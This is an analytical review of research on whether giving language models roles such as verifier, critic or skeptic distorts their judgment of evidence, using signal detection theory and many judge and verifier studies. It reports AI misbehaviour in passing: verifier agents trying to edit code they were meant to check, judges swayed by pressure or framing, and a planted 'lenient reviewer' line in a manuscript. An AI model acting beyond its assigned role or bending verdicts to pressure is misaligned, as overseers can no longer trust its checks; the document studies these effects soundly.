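# Does Giving a Language Model the Role of Verifier or Critic Impair Its Evaluation of Evidence?

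## Roles, evidence and three kinds of impairment

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. Companies and researchers use these models to judge as well as to write. A model may grade an answer, check a claim against its sources, review a change to a computer program, or decide whether another model has finished its task. The prompt often gives the model a role, such as critic, verifier, skeptic or independent reviewer, before the material it has to judge.

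Text of this sort, which gives the model an identity or a part to play, is a role instruction. Some role instructions assign an epistemic role, meaning a role defined by a particular way of treating claims. A verifier decides whether a claim or a piece of work is correct or supported, a critic looks for its faults, and an advocate defends it or reads it charitably. People in these roles can read the same document differently, as a barrister and a judge do with a witness statement. Whether a role makes a language model's verdicts worse depends on which of at least three meanings of "worse" is used.

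### How a role gets into a model

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that every chat model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An application keeps the conversation as a list of messages. A template joins the list into one string, with markers that show where each message begins and who sent it, and the model continues the string. A role instruction usually goes in the system message, which holds directions on how the model should act. The system message usually comes first, so the model receives the role instruction before the claim and the evidence.

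Hugging Face illustrates this with a system message that tells the model to be a friendly chatbot in the style of a pirate. When a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model answers in thick pirate dialect that the number is none, because helicopters are flying machines and not food. The role changes the model's style without making its answer wrong, which is roughly what a developer would hope for from any role.

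Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends setting a role in the system prompt. Its example is one sentence that makes the model a coding assistant specializing in Python. Anthropic holds that even a single sentence makes a difference to the model's behaviour and tone. Whether the assistant also judges Python code more accurately is a separate question.

"Role" has a second technical sense. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, every message has a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) that records its source and determines its authority. "You are a critic" is text inside a message that has one of these roles. A developer's instruction outranks a user's, and text inside a quoted document has no authority by default. A developer's "you are a critic" should therefore prevail over a user's "you are an advocate", and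 a line reading "you are a lenient reviewer" that an author has planted in a manuscript should have no effect. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match the document.

A sentence assigning a role can change a model's verdict on a claim, even if it contains no information about the claim, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the text so far. If the reply is one word, the relevant quantity is P(accept | role, task, evidence), which can change when the role does. In ordinary writing, a passage that introduces its speaker as a critic tends to go on to objections, so the critic role makes objections more likely.

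Anthropic's *The persona selection model* develops this idea further. It argues that a model must learn to simulate the characters in a text to predict that text well, and that the later stages of training refine one of those characters, the helpful Assistant, without replacing the underlying mechanism. If that is right, a role instruction adjusts which character the model simulates. Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that the account is complete or that it will hold as the later stages of training grow.

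None of this shows whether the role improves or impairs the model's evaluation of evidence. A model that continues a text in a critic's manner might pick up a good critic's skill at raising correct objections, a poor critic's readiness to reject claims over quibbles, or both.

### One name, several jobs

Developers use epistemic roles wherever one model checks another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list code review, content moderation, compliance review and question answering from retrieved documents as areas where models now audit models, and they describe "verifier" and "critic" personas as widely adopted in multi-model systems. Some developers also give a model the role of referee for a scientific paper. In a survey of models that plan and act, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give manager, worker and critic as their example of explicit role assignment.

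*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the members of multi-model panels by function. Adversarial members raise objections that later stages must address. Others bring a particular perspective, as in one system where members acting as professional and lay judges each recommend a sentence before they deliberate. Analytical members break the work into inspectable pieces. The rest control the verdict by merging opinions or deciding when the discussion stops.

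A role's name is a poor guide to how the role is implemented. The survey found the same label used for a persona prompt, a structured workflow, a fixed rule that counts agreement, and a component that runs code. Roles with adversarial or perspective names were mostly persona prompts. You et al. do not count a panel as doing collaborative checking if its members differ only in persona name and each repeats the same overall scoring, and that distinction seems right.

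The word "verifier" refers to different roles in different studies. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), a verifier receives a scientific claim and five retrieved sentences. Using only those sentences, it answers that they support the claim, contradict it, or are insufficient to decide. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) test teams of models on software and data tasks. A Planner reads the full requirements, an Executor edits the files from a summary, and a Verifier reads the requirements and read-only evidence of the Executor's work before passing or failing the submission. A finding about the first kind of verifier may not apply to the second.

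Permissions also affect how a verifier behaves. Kim and colleagues note that most systems assign roles by prompt alone, so nothing stops the "verifier" from doing the work it is supposed to check. They compared prompt-only teams with teams whose boundaries the operating system enforced. Pass rates were statistically indistinguishable, but the Verifier tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times under prompts alone and 72 times under enforcement.

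Role instructions also tend to come with other instructions or information. One system prompt in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) opens with a role ("You are a highly skeptical, rigorous reasoner") and then adds a rule, which is to ignore all hints from the user. Chen and colleagues gave their models a role (independent quality-control reviewer), information about error rates (the assistant under review is sometimes wrong) and a task (verify claims against the evidence). A sensible judge would adjust its assessments in response to the information alone, whatever its role.

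### What it is to evaluate evidence

A model evaluates the evidence for a claim to the extent that its verdict would change if the evidence changed in a relevant way. This counterfactual definition is better than one based on whether the model discusses the evidence, because a model can do that at length without the evidence affecting its verdict. Suppose the claim is that a drug halved deaths in a trial, and a table shows deaths of 10% without the drug and 5% with it. The verdict should reverse if the second figure is changed to 10%, but not if only the table's typeface is changed.

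The definition requires only that some sufficiently large change in the evidence would change the verdict, not that every relevant change would. If five good trials support a claim, losing one may rightly reduce confidence slightly without changing the verdict.

Evaluating evidence well requires both responding to new facts and resisting pressure. *BeliefScope* (2026) separates revision that follows new diagnostic facts from shifts that follow pressure, such as a stakeholder's authority, urgency, financial interest or preferred conclusion, when no relevant fact has been added. It instructs the model to revise when the case evidence changes what the facts support, and separately instructs it not to change its judgement merely because someone pressures it. Neither instruction implies the other, which suggests that the two abilities are distinct. A role could in principle impair either one.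 For example, an obstinate critic would resist pressure perfectly but would also ignore new facts.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures sensitivity to irrelevant changes with the verdict shift rate. A judge compares two responses, one labelled as written by a human and the other as written by a model. The experimenter then swaps only the labels, and the rate is the share of verdicts that change. A low rate is good but proves little on its own, since a judge that always picked the first response would score zero.

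A model's explanation may not be a reliable substitute for such comparisons. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges on claims whose evidence conflicts, according to the reference labels. Each judge first listed the items for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with the list in front of it. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose one side, its list contained opposing items in 18 of 27 cases. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33 cases, and less often of two open-weight judges, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37. Some of those judges may have weighed the opposing items and found them weak, but we can't determine this from the lists. We likewise can't determine from a critic's list of faults whether those faults produced the rejection.

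### Threshold, sensitivity and pre-emption

Suppose a model rejects more claims as a critic than under the neutral control, in which the same model gets the same task and evidence but no role instruction. This difference in verdicts is the role effect, and it could have three different causes.

The role may have moved the model's threshold, the amount of support a claim needs before the model accepts it. It may have reduced the model's sensitivity, so that its verdicts separate good claims from bad ones less well. Or it may have pre-empted the evidence, so that the role determines the verdict whatever the evidence is.

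Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, puts numbers on threshold and sensitivity. Imagine that every claim strikes the judge as having some amount of support. Good claims mostly score higher than bad ones, but the two heaps overlap, and the judge accepts whatever falls above a line. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the heaps in units of their spread. The threshold, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of good claims that the judge accepts and F the share of bad claims that it accepts. Then

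d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A positive c means a strict judge. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to the question of when a language model should act, with a positive c again marking the conservative side. Chen and colleagues count rejection as the positive response, which leaves d′ alone and reverses the sign of c, so a suspicious judge has a negative c in their work.

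Now give three judges the same 100 good claims and 100 bad ones. The numbers are invented.

| Judge | Good claims accepted | Bad claims accepted | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral control | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 | 160 of 200 |
| Critic A | 60 | 8 | 1.66 | 0.58 | 152 of 200 |
| Critic B | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 140 of 200 |

For critic A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.08) is −1.41, which gives a d′ of 1.66 and a c of 0.58. It is much stricter than the control but tells good claims from bad almost as well. Critic B rejects just as many good claims but still accepts 20 bad ones, so its d′ drops to about 1.1. The results for good claims alone cannot distinguish the two critics, because each wrongly rejects 40. Accuracy can also mislead, because critic A gets eight fewer verdicts right than the control despite having a similar d′.

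Whether critic A is impaired depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a false acceptance (approving a bad claim) does k times as much harm as a false rejection (turning away a good one). The control's errors then do 20 + 20k units of harm and critic A's do 40 + 8k, so critic A is the better judge when k exceeds 5/3. For a patch to a hospital's drug-dosing software, k is surely far above that, and for a brainstorming session it is probably below. The mix of claims also matters. If both errors do equal harm, critic A is still better when more than five in eight claims are bad. Critic B's errors do 40 + 20k units of harm, and it is worse than the control at every k and in every mix that includes some good claims.

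So a moved threshold need not be an impairment, and in one experiment it looks like an improvement. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), three models checked mathematical solutions. Some prompts also contained a finished exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of equal length, this lowered false rejections of correct solutions by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. After statistical correction, the change in threshold was still significant in 13 of the 15, but the change in d′ was significant in none. The verifiers had become more lenient, and there was needless strictness to remove. When the researchers examined 50 of the false rejections by hand, 82% were indeed the verifier's mistakes. The cause was earlier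 context, not a role label, but the arithmetic is the same for any cause.

Chen and colleagues found a shift with much less benefit. Their five models reviewed recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how an assistant had supposedly checked its work. In the most susceptible model, longer accounts raised the share of correct recommendations it rejected from 58% to 96%. Across all five, the models already caught 99.3% of planted errors when no account was present, so rejecting more recommendations could catch almost no additional errors.

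The remedies differ too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which addresses the related problem of replacing one judging model with another, recommends recalibrating if only the zero point of the scores has moved and withholding the new judge if it can no longer detect differences in quality. The same reasoning applies to roles. A developer can correct for a critic that is merely strict by asking for less support or by giving its rejections less weight, but no such adjustment can restore the distinctions that critic B fails to draw.

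Pre-emption is harder to detect from these figures. A critic that rejected everything would have a d′ of zero, but so would one that read all the evidence and understood none of it. Partial pre-emption is even harder to detect. Suppose a critic rejects a random quarter of all claims regardless of the evidence and judges the rest exactly as the control does. It accepts 60 good claims and 15 bad ones, for a d′ of 1.29 and a c of 0.39. A critic that weighed the evidence on every claim, but was somewhat stricter than the control and somewhat worse at telling good claims from bad, could produce the same figures. Only changing the evidence while keeping the role constant, or perhaps taking a measurement inside the model, would reveal the difference.

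The sampling error of d′ is twice that of c, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn that their own test of d′ is half as sensitive by construction, so "no detectable change in sensitivity" is weaker evidence of no change than it sounds. With 100 claims of each sort, even critic B's large loss in d′ is only about two standard errors if the samples are independent.

The formulas also assume that good and bad claims are equally spread out. If the spread of the bad claims were 0.8 times that of the good ones, the neutral control could raise its line until it accepted only 8 bad claims, and its d′ would rise from 1.68 to 1.80 with no gain in discernment. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the version for unequal spreads, which takes the ratio of the two spreads from the judge's confidence ratings.

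### Failing in a role and failing because of it

In TeamBench, Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that an automatic grader failed, in a pool of 1,083. This does not show that the role caused the errors. The tasks are hard, the Verifier sees the Executor's work only through read-only evidence, and the models may be poor at this kind of checking whatever role they are given.

Two studies compared results with and without the Verifier, but neither comparison isolates the role instruction. When Kim and colleagues removed the Verifier, using one model on 155 tasks, the average partial score rose by 5.5 points. *Global Coherence* (2026), a reanalysis of released TeamBench runs from six models on 28 tasks, found the pass rate 11 to 12 points lower without the Verifier. Both results can be right because the measures and samples differ. Removing the Verifier also removes a second reading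 of the requirements, a final sign-off and the computation used for both. *Global Coherence* treats its own comparison as descriptive because team structure and computing budget vary together.

The missing comparison is a small one, in which the same model gets the same requirements and evidence and is asked whether the submission passes, with and without the sentence that makes it a verifier. Some of any difference would be noise, because deleting a sentence also rewords the prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and found that rewording a request without changing its meaning reduced agreement on all four of its tasks. A difference can be attributed to the role only if it is larger than the effect of rewording alone.

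The role's effect depends on how the Verifiers' 49.4% approval rate for failing submissions compares with the rate for the same model without the title. If the untitled model also approved about 49%, the role would have had no effect on false acceptance. If it approved 65%, the role would have prevented many false acceptances. If it approved 30%, the role would look harmful, though that could change after comparing how many good submissions each version rejected.

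## How a role moves the threshold for a verdict

A role can change a verdict without changing how the model reads the evidence. Suppose the model finds the same degree of support for a claim with or without a role. It must still decide whether that support is enough. The word "critic" implies that the worst mistake is to miss a fault, so the model requires more support. It requires less as an "advocate", because that word implies that the worst mistake is to dismiss something sound. Verdicts change only for claims that are neither overwhelmingly supported nor baseless.

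Signal detection theory gives the threshold that does the least harm. If a false acceptance does k times as much harm as a false rejection, and there are b bad claims for every g good ones, the best threshold is

c = ln(k × b/g) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Critic A from the invented example, with a d′ of 1.66 and a c of 0.58, has the right threshold for a judge that sees equal numbers of good and bad claims and treats a false acceptance as 2.6 times as harmful as a false rejection. The same threshold is right for a judge that treats both errors alike and expects 72% of claims to be bad. The critic role could suggest either, since people seldom ask a critic to look at work they already know to be sound. The verdicts alone don't reveal which one the model inferred.

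Critic A's accuracy also depends on the proportion of good claims it receives. The neutral control scores 80% whatever the proportion. Critic A, which is right about 60% of good claims and 92% of bad ones, scores 76% when half the claims are good. When one in five is good, its accuracy is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 92% = 85.6%, and when four in five are good, it is 66.4%. A developer who compared the two on a balanced benchmark would reject the critic, even if most of the drafts it would check were bad.

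Out of 1,000 claims, 200 of which are good, the control approves 160 good claims and 160 bad ones, while critic A approves 120 good and 64 bad. About two-thirds of the claims critic A approves are good, compared with half for the control, but critic A also rejects 40 more good claims.

Real judges can lose this much accuracy from a shift in threshold alone. When Chen and colleagues showed reviewing models longer accounts of an assistant's checks, pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, but d′ stayed between about 2.4 and 2.7. They attribute the whole fall to the threshold shift.

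### Strict and lenient instructions to the same model

To isolate a threshold shift, a study has to test one model under several instructions and measure both error rates. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on scientific claims using two permissive prompts, two strict prompts and a plain baseline. The permissive prompts told the model to reject a claim only if the evidence contradicted it, while the strict prompts told it to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part. One prompt of each kind also made the model list the claim's parts first.

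A ROC curve plots the share of good claims accepted against the share of bad claims accepted. A judge stays on the same curve when only its threshold changes, and moves to a lower curve if it gets worse at telling good claims from bad. The five prompts lay along a single curve in order of strictness. Each stricter prompt rejected more bad claims but also more good ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, under the plain prompt, fell on the same curve as Gemini but at a stricter point. The acceptance rates for clinical-trial claims are consistent with this. Gemini accepted 86.1% of good claims and 26.1% of bad claims whose most prominent part was true, while Sonnet accepted 75.7% and 13.8%. These rates give nearly equal d′ values of 1.73 for Gemini and 1.79 for Sonnet, but thresholds of −0.22 and 0.20. Sonnet caught more of the bad claims mostly because its threshold was stricter.

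Strictness might still improve the reasons for a rejection. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check its own answers. Under the strict rule, the share of correct rejections that identified the real error rose from 25.3% to 27.3% on science questions and from 25.6% to 29.0% on competition mathematics. Each set had only 200 problems, so these gains could be noise. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) suggests the opposite. It tested five models on questions about text in images, including some invalid questions. A milder instruction, to verify only if needed, reduced refusals of valid questions in all five models. It also reduced cases where a model noticed that a question was invalid but misdiagnosed why, although some models lost diagnostic accuracy overall.

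These instructions state a rule, whereas "you are a skeptic" leaves the model to infer one. Explicit rules can have large effects. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged whether items were safe, first under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. They changed 32% to 70.5% of their verdicts, and at least 99% of the changes went from unsafe to safe. Verdicts on ambiguous items changed more often than verdicts on clear ones, as one would expect if the threshold had moved, but the models still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on clear items.

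*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested personas rather than rubrics. The judges were small models with at most 14 billion parameters. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. It made 64,824 of these decisions with no persona and the same number under each of six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one. The table gives the accuracy of some of the judges when they replied with a single word and when they reasoned in writing first.

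| Judge | Reply | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | One word | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoned | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% |
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% |
| Phi-4 | One word | 89.55% | 89.80% | 89.33% |

The two large losses fit the threshold account. Laddha and colleagues say that the lenient LLaMA accepted wrong answers and the strict Phi-4-mini second-guessed right ones. But they report accuracy rather than the two error rates, so d′ could have fallen as well.

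The role barely changed the strongest judges' verdicts, but their thresholds may still have moved. These judges had the reference answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers, which leaves few borderline cases. A threshold can then move a long way without changing many verdicts. The role might affect the same judges more if they had to weigh conflicting evidence without a reference answer.

Qwen3-4B is the odd case because the strict and lenient personas both made it more accurate, which threshold shifts can't easily explain. The two personas should move the threshold in opposite directions, and accuracy normally peaks at one threshold and declines on either side, so at most one of them should help. All six personas raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy, and all six lowered Phi-4-mini's when it answered in one word. Perhaps adding any paragraph affected accuracy, regardless of what the paragraph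 said.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) gives some support to that suspicion. Across 60 judge designs, longer and more detailed prompts made judges stricter, while accuracy stayed similar. The leniency rate fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with a long one. Since a role instruction also lengthens the prompt, a neutral control prompt needs filler of about the same length for a fair comparison.

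A neutral prompt can also produce unbalanced verdicts. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), Mistral-7B under a neutral prompt recognized 91% of supported claims but only 19% of contradicted ones. An instruction to be skeptical might help that model. In the same paper, prompts that emphasized supporting or refuting evidence mainly changed which classes of claim the models got right, with little general improvement.

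The broadest comparison, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), tested eight families of system prompt across 13 models, but it measured safety responses rather than judgments of evidence. The choice of family accounted for 28.6% of the variance in threshold that other factors left unexplained, and 8.0% of the corresponding variance in sensitivity (d′). If judging evidence works similarly, a role should affect both threshold and sensitivity, but threshold more.

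### Three roles reading the same evidence

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert. All three received the same claim and evidence and judged whether the evidence supported the claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and unsupported parts. The advocate accepted a paraphrase or direct inference as support. The domain expert checked that the evidence covered the claim's entities, quantities and relations. After giving independent verdicts, each copy received the others' arguments and could revise its verdict. A fixed rule then selected the majority verdict, and the skeptic could veto a claim only if there was no majority.

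Ji used 1,950 items from six datasets and ran every item under all six speaking orders. Half of the items in each dataset were supported. The table shows how the panel's results differed from a single judge's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (subtly edited Wikipedia facts) | +18.0 | −1.1 | +8.5 |
| RAGTruth (answers from retrieved documents) | −6.7 | +10.7 | +2.0 |
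| Composed (four claims joined, all must hold) | +3.6 | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| HaluEval (question answering) | +2.4 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| WiCE (detailed Wikipedia claims) | −8.0 | +4.1 | −2.0 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | −7.1 | −1.7 | −4.4 |

Ji interprets these as threshold shifts, which help when they offset the single judge's main error and hurt otherwise. RAGTruth fits this interpretation well because the single judge had accepted too much and the panel was stricter. If abstentions count as errors, as they do in Ji's analysis, d′ is 0.83 for the single judge and 0.85 for the panel.

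The other datasets fit a pure threshold shift less well. On VitaminC, a shift big enough to raise accuracy on supported claims by 18 points would have lowered accuracy on unsupported ones by about 7 points, but the panel lost only 1.1. Its d′ was also higher, at roughly 2.3 against the single judge's 1.9. On SciFact, the panel did worse on both kinds of claim, which a threshold shift alone cannot produce. On Composed, both the single judge and the panel rejected nearly everything and scored close to 50%.

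These results don't isolate the effect of roles because the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, which Ji calls the study's largest limitation. When a reasoning model served as the single judge, the panel's 8.5-point advantage on VitaminC became a 1.3-point deficit. The study didn't test a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge with the same evidence and no role, which is the control needed.

Ji's comparisons within the panel avoid this problem because every member is the same model. They bear on two ways a discussion could change a verdict. One is evidence expansion, in which a later round adds evidence or an independent inference that the first round lacked, and the other is recalibration, in which the members judge the same evidence by a different threshold. The panel could not look up other sources, so expansion could come only from noticing or inferring something the first round had missed.

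Second-round arguments contained little new. Ji converted each argument into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured its distance from the first-round material. Over about 61,000 observations, the median distance was 0.068, and 95% were below 0.347. This favours recalibration, but not decisively, because pointing out that a trial had 40 patients, not 400, could rightly reverse a verdict while hardly changing the argument's numerical representation.

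Speaking order also mattered, because the first speaker tended to pull the panel towards its role's preferred verdict. Skeptic-first panels leaned towards rejection and advocate-first panels towards acceptance. The model, evidence and role prompts were the same in every order, so the comparison isolates the effect of a role's position, but it doesn't test the effect of including the role at all. Accuracy varied across orders by 8 points on SciFact and by 1.6 to 4 points on the other datasets. Mazaheri and Mazaheri describe a related result by Temkit (2026), who found across 12 models that judgements drift towards the polarity of the preceding conversation, mainly on items where the model was already uncertain.

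Judges given different roles did not err independently. The advocate's errors correlated with the domain expert's at 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset. The skeptic's errors were more distinct on some datasets, correlating at 0.29 with the advocate's on WiCE, but the advocate and expert could always outvote the skeptic when they agreed.

Ji then tested whether better role prompts would fix the panel. An automated procedure used the panel's failures to write seven alternative sets of prompts, and Ji compared each with the original on 120 fresh items. The best came from a search that began with the skeptic, and it raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. It instructed the skeptic not to reject valid paraphrases and direct inferences, and to reject rather than abstain when support was missing. The new prompts corrected seven items and introduced no new errors. The original panel had abstained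 on all seven, so the gain came from committing to a verdict on evidence the panel already had. On a second set of 120 items, the gain was 5 points. But the first result is no longer statistically significant after correction for the seven alternatives tested, and repeated runs of the original panel varied by about 3.3 points.

The panel got the other 49 items wrong under the original prompts and under every rewrite. Ji takes this as a sign that rewording roles does not create a new ability to verify. That may be right, but a badly placed threshold could also explain the errors, because 40 of the 49 were supported claims that the panel rejected, out of only 60 supported claims in the set. A much more lenient panel might have accepted many of these claims, along with an unknown number of unsupported ones, but none of the seven rewrites was lenient enough to test this. The items may also have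 been unusually hard, since the panel averaged about 74% across the six datasets in the main study.

### Scores in peer review

A review of a scientific paper usually ends in a score instead of a yes or no, and roles change these scores too. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had three models review machine-learning papers as an undergraduate, a PhD student, an industry expert and a professor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a score of 8 ("accept") 57.7% more often as a PhD student than with no specified role. GPT-4o's largest increase was 51.3%, as an industry expert, and DeepSeek-V3's was 20.5%.

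However, the "no role" baseline already pushes the model to be strict. Its prompt calls the model "a very strict reviewer" and warns it not to give uniformly high scores. The PhD-student prompt contains neither phrase. The professor prompt asks for a strict reviewer but omits the warning, and Claude's rate of 8s rose by 53.5% under that prompt too. Much of the apparent effect of seniority or expertise might therefore come from removing the one-sentence warning about high scores.

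In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (2025), Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues asked three models to review 400 conference papers, half accepted and half rejected, first under a standard prompt and then under one that told the model to recommend rejection and give a low score. On papers from one conference, ICLR, GPT-4o mini's mean score fell from 5.54 to 4.03 out of 10, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 4.48 to 3.10. This mostly shows that the models follow instructions, because the prompt specified the verdict. The scores also bunched together. Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation fell from 1.11 to 0.44, which leaves less room to distinguish a good paper from a bad one.

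Without a ground truth, review scores can show that a role changed a model's scoring but not whether the new scores are more accurate. A role that lowers every paper's score by one point preserves the ranking, whereas one that lowers strong papers' scores more than weak papers' makes the two harder to tell apart, even though the mean may fall by the same amount. Comparing the rankings under two roles would distinguish these cases, but a ranking that stays the same may still be inaccurate.

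Conference decisions provide a rough reference. Under the standard prompt, Bonifazi and colleagues found that the models' scores differed significantly between accepted and rejected papers in only 9 of 24 comparisons. Human scores differed significantly in all eight comparisons, but this test favors the humans because their scores helped determine the decisions. If a model barely separates accepted from rejected papers, it has little ability to tell good papers from bad that a role could impair, so a fall in its average score is poor evidence that the role made it a worse judge.

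## How a role changes the reading of the same evidence

A company reports $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, along with a tax dispute that could cost it $5.6 billion. One analyst concludes that the company can easily afford to lose the dispute. Another concludes that its managers are playing down a serious threat. The second analyst isn't necessarily applying a stricter threshold, because the two disagree about how to interpret the facts.

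A role could change how much weight a model gives a fact for or against a claim. This is hard to detect from verdicts, because a role that lowers the apparent support for every claim by the same amount produces the same verdicts as a higher threshold for accepting claims. The change shows up in verdicts only when the role alters the model's assessment of some facts or claims more than others.

### Nine investors and one set of filings

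*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that large American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each model read up to eight passages from a filing and gave it two scores from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish). The evidence score had to reflect what a neutral analyst would conclude from the passages alone, and the system prompt stated that it must not depend on the role or the user. The personalized score could take either into account.

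The roles were nine kinds of investor. A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, had to be skeptical of management and probe for hidden liabilities. A long-only investor, who profits when it rises, had to lean towards finding durable strengths. These two resemble a critic and an advocate. The comparison prompt isn't quite a neutral control, because it also assigned a role, a careful financial analyst, and told the model to reason only from the evidence shown.

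In the first of three conditions, the search query included the role, so the role affected both which passages the search retrieved and how the model read them. In the second, a neutral query retrieved the passages once per filing, so every role read the same text. The third condition kept those passages but made the model the careful analyst again and moved the investor's outlook into a profile of the user. The profile corresponding to the short seller role, for example, was "tail-risk-focused".

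The effect of a role is the average difference between the evidence score under that role and the score that the same model gave the same filing as the careful analyst. Call this effect β₁ in the first condition and β₂ in the second. In the third condition, call the profile's effect on the evidence score γ and its effect on the personalized score δ. Asaad and colleagues then define four measures:

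bias = |β₁|

retention = |β₂| / |β₁|

shrinkage = 1 − |γ| / |β₂|

leakage = |γ| / (|γ| + |δ|)

Bias is the size of the shift, and retention is the share of that shift that remains when the model reads the same passages in every role. Shrinkage is the share of the remaining shift that disappears when the outlook is the user's. Leakage is 0 if the profile affects only the personalized score and 0.5 if it affects both scores equally.

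DeepSeek-V3.1 had a bias of 0.23 in the role of a short seller. Holding the passages fixed lowered the bias to about 0.195, so retention was about 85%. Turning the role into a user profile then lowered it to about 0.045, a shrinkage of about 77% of what remained.

Across the twelve models, the mean bias was 0.20, a tenth of the scale's width, and 69% of the effect remained when the evidence was identical. For the short seller role alone, 89% of the effect remained in the median model. Models differed widely, with an average bias of 0.02 for gemma-4-31B-it and 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Larger models were not reliably less biased, since gpt-oss-120b had about twice the bias of gpt-oss-20b.

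The 0.20 figure is higher than it would be for a typical role because it averages the four outlooks with the strongest effects among those that had a matching user profile. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the mean over all nine roles is about 0.11. Two small Gemma models became more bullish in the risk manager's role, although Asaad and colleagues describe all twelve models as becoming more bearish.

The 69% should also be interpreted with care, because the roles had mostly retrieved the same passages. Two roles shared about six of their eight passages (an overlap of about 0.66, measured as shared passages divided by all distinct passages the two retrieved). Fixing passages that were already so similar could remove little of the effect. If a role searched a much larger collection, such as the whole web, selection might account for more of its bias.

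### Different weights or a different scale

Asaad and colleagues singled out a quarterly report from Coca-Cola, the company with the tax dispute, because the long-only investor and the short seller disagreed about it more than about any other filing. Both read the same passages, which covered the cash and the dispute. The long-only investor gave an evidence score of +0.20 and recommended buying, while the short seller gave −0.30 and recommended selling. In their explanations, the long-only investor treated the dispute as a known and manageable risk, and the short seller treated it as a major red flag.

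This looks like a change in interpretation, although the choice of passages mattered more here. The two scores differed by 1.20 when each role chose its own passages, and fixing the passages removed 58% of that gap. Asaad and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement on this report to interpretation, but by their own figures most of it came from the choice of passages.

The explanations might also be poor guides to how the model reached its scores. Asaad and colleagues measured how closely DeepSeek-V3.1's explanation under each role or profile resembled its neutral explanation of the same filing. The median similarity rose from 0.72 to 0.81 when they fixed the passages, and then to 0.85 when they turned roles into profiles. Fixing the passages changed the explanations more than the reframing did, but the reframing changed the scores more. If each score followed from its explanation, the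 two should change together.

The order in which a role ranks companies is better evidence, because a uniform shift in scores would not change it. Asaad and colleagues ranked the filings by evidence score and compared the share returns of the top and bottom fifths over the following year. On average across the models, the top fifth outperformed the bottom fifth by 3.84 percentage points under the long-only role, 2.72 under the short seller and only 0.08 under the risk manager. But the risk manager's scores were more strongly related than any other role's to a share's volatility over the next month.

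The risk manager role may have led the model to rate how badly things could go wrong for a company instead of how good its outlook is, which would produce this pattern. A critic could similarly report how many objections can be raised against a claim when the task asks whether the claim is true. But Asaad and colleagues give no comparable return figure for the careful analyst, so we can't tell which roles made the ranking more informative and which made it less so.

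### Giving the outlook to the user

Changing the short seller from a role into a matching user profile reduced its influence on the evidence score by a median of 73%, and by between 51% and 87% in individual models. Mean leakage was 0.19, ranging from 0.05 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to 0.37 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so most of the profile's influence went to the personalized score, where it belonged.

Asaad and colleagues conclude that an outlook distorts a judgment less when it describes the person the assistant serves than when it defines the assistant. In a check on two of the twelve models, the effect of the person's profile was only 16% to 39% of the role's effect whether the model gave one score or two, so having two separate scores was not the main cause of the difference.

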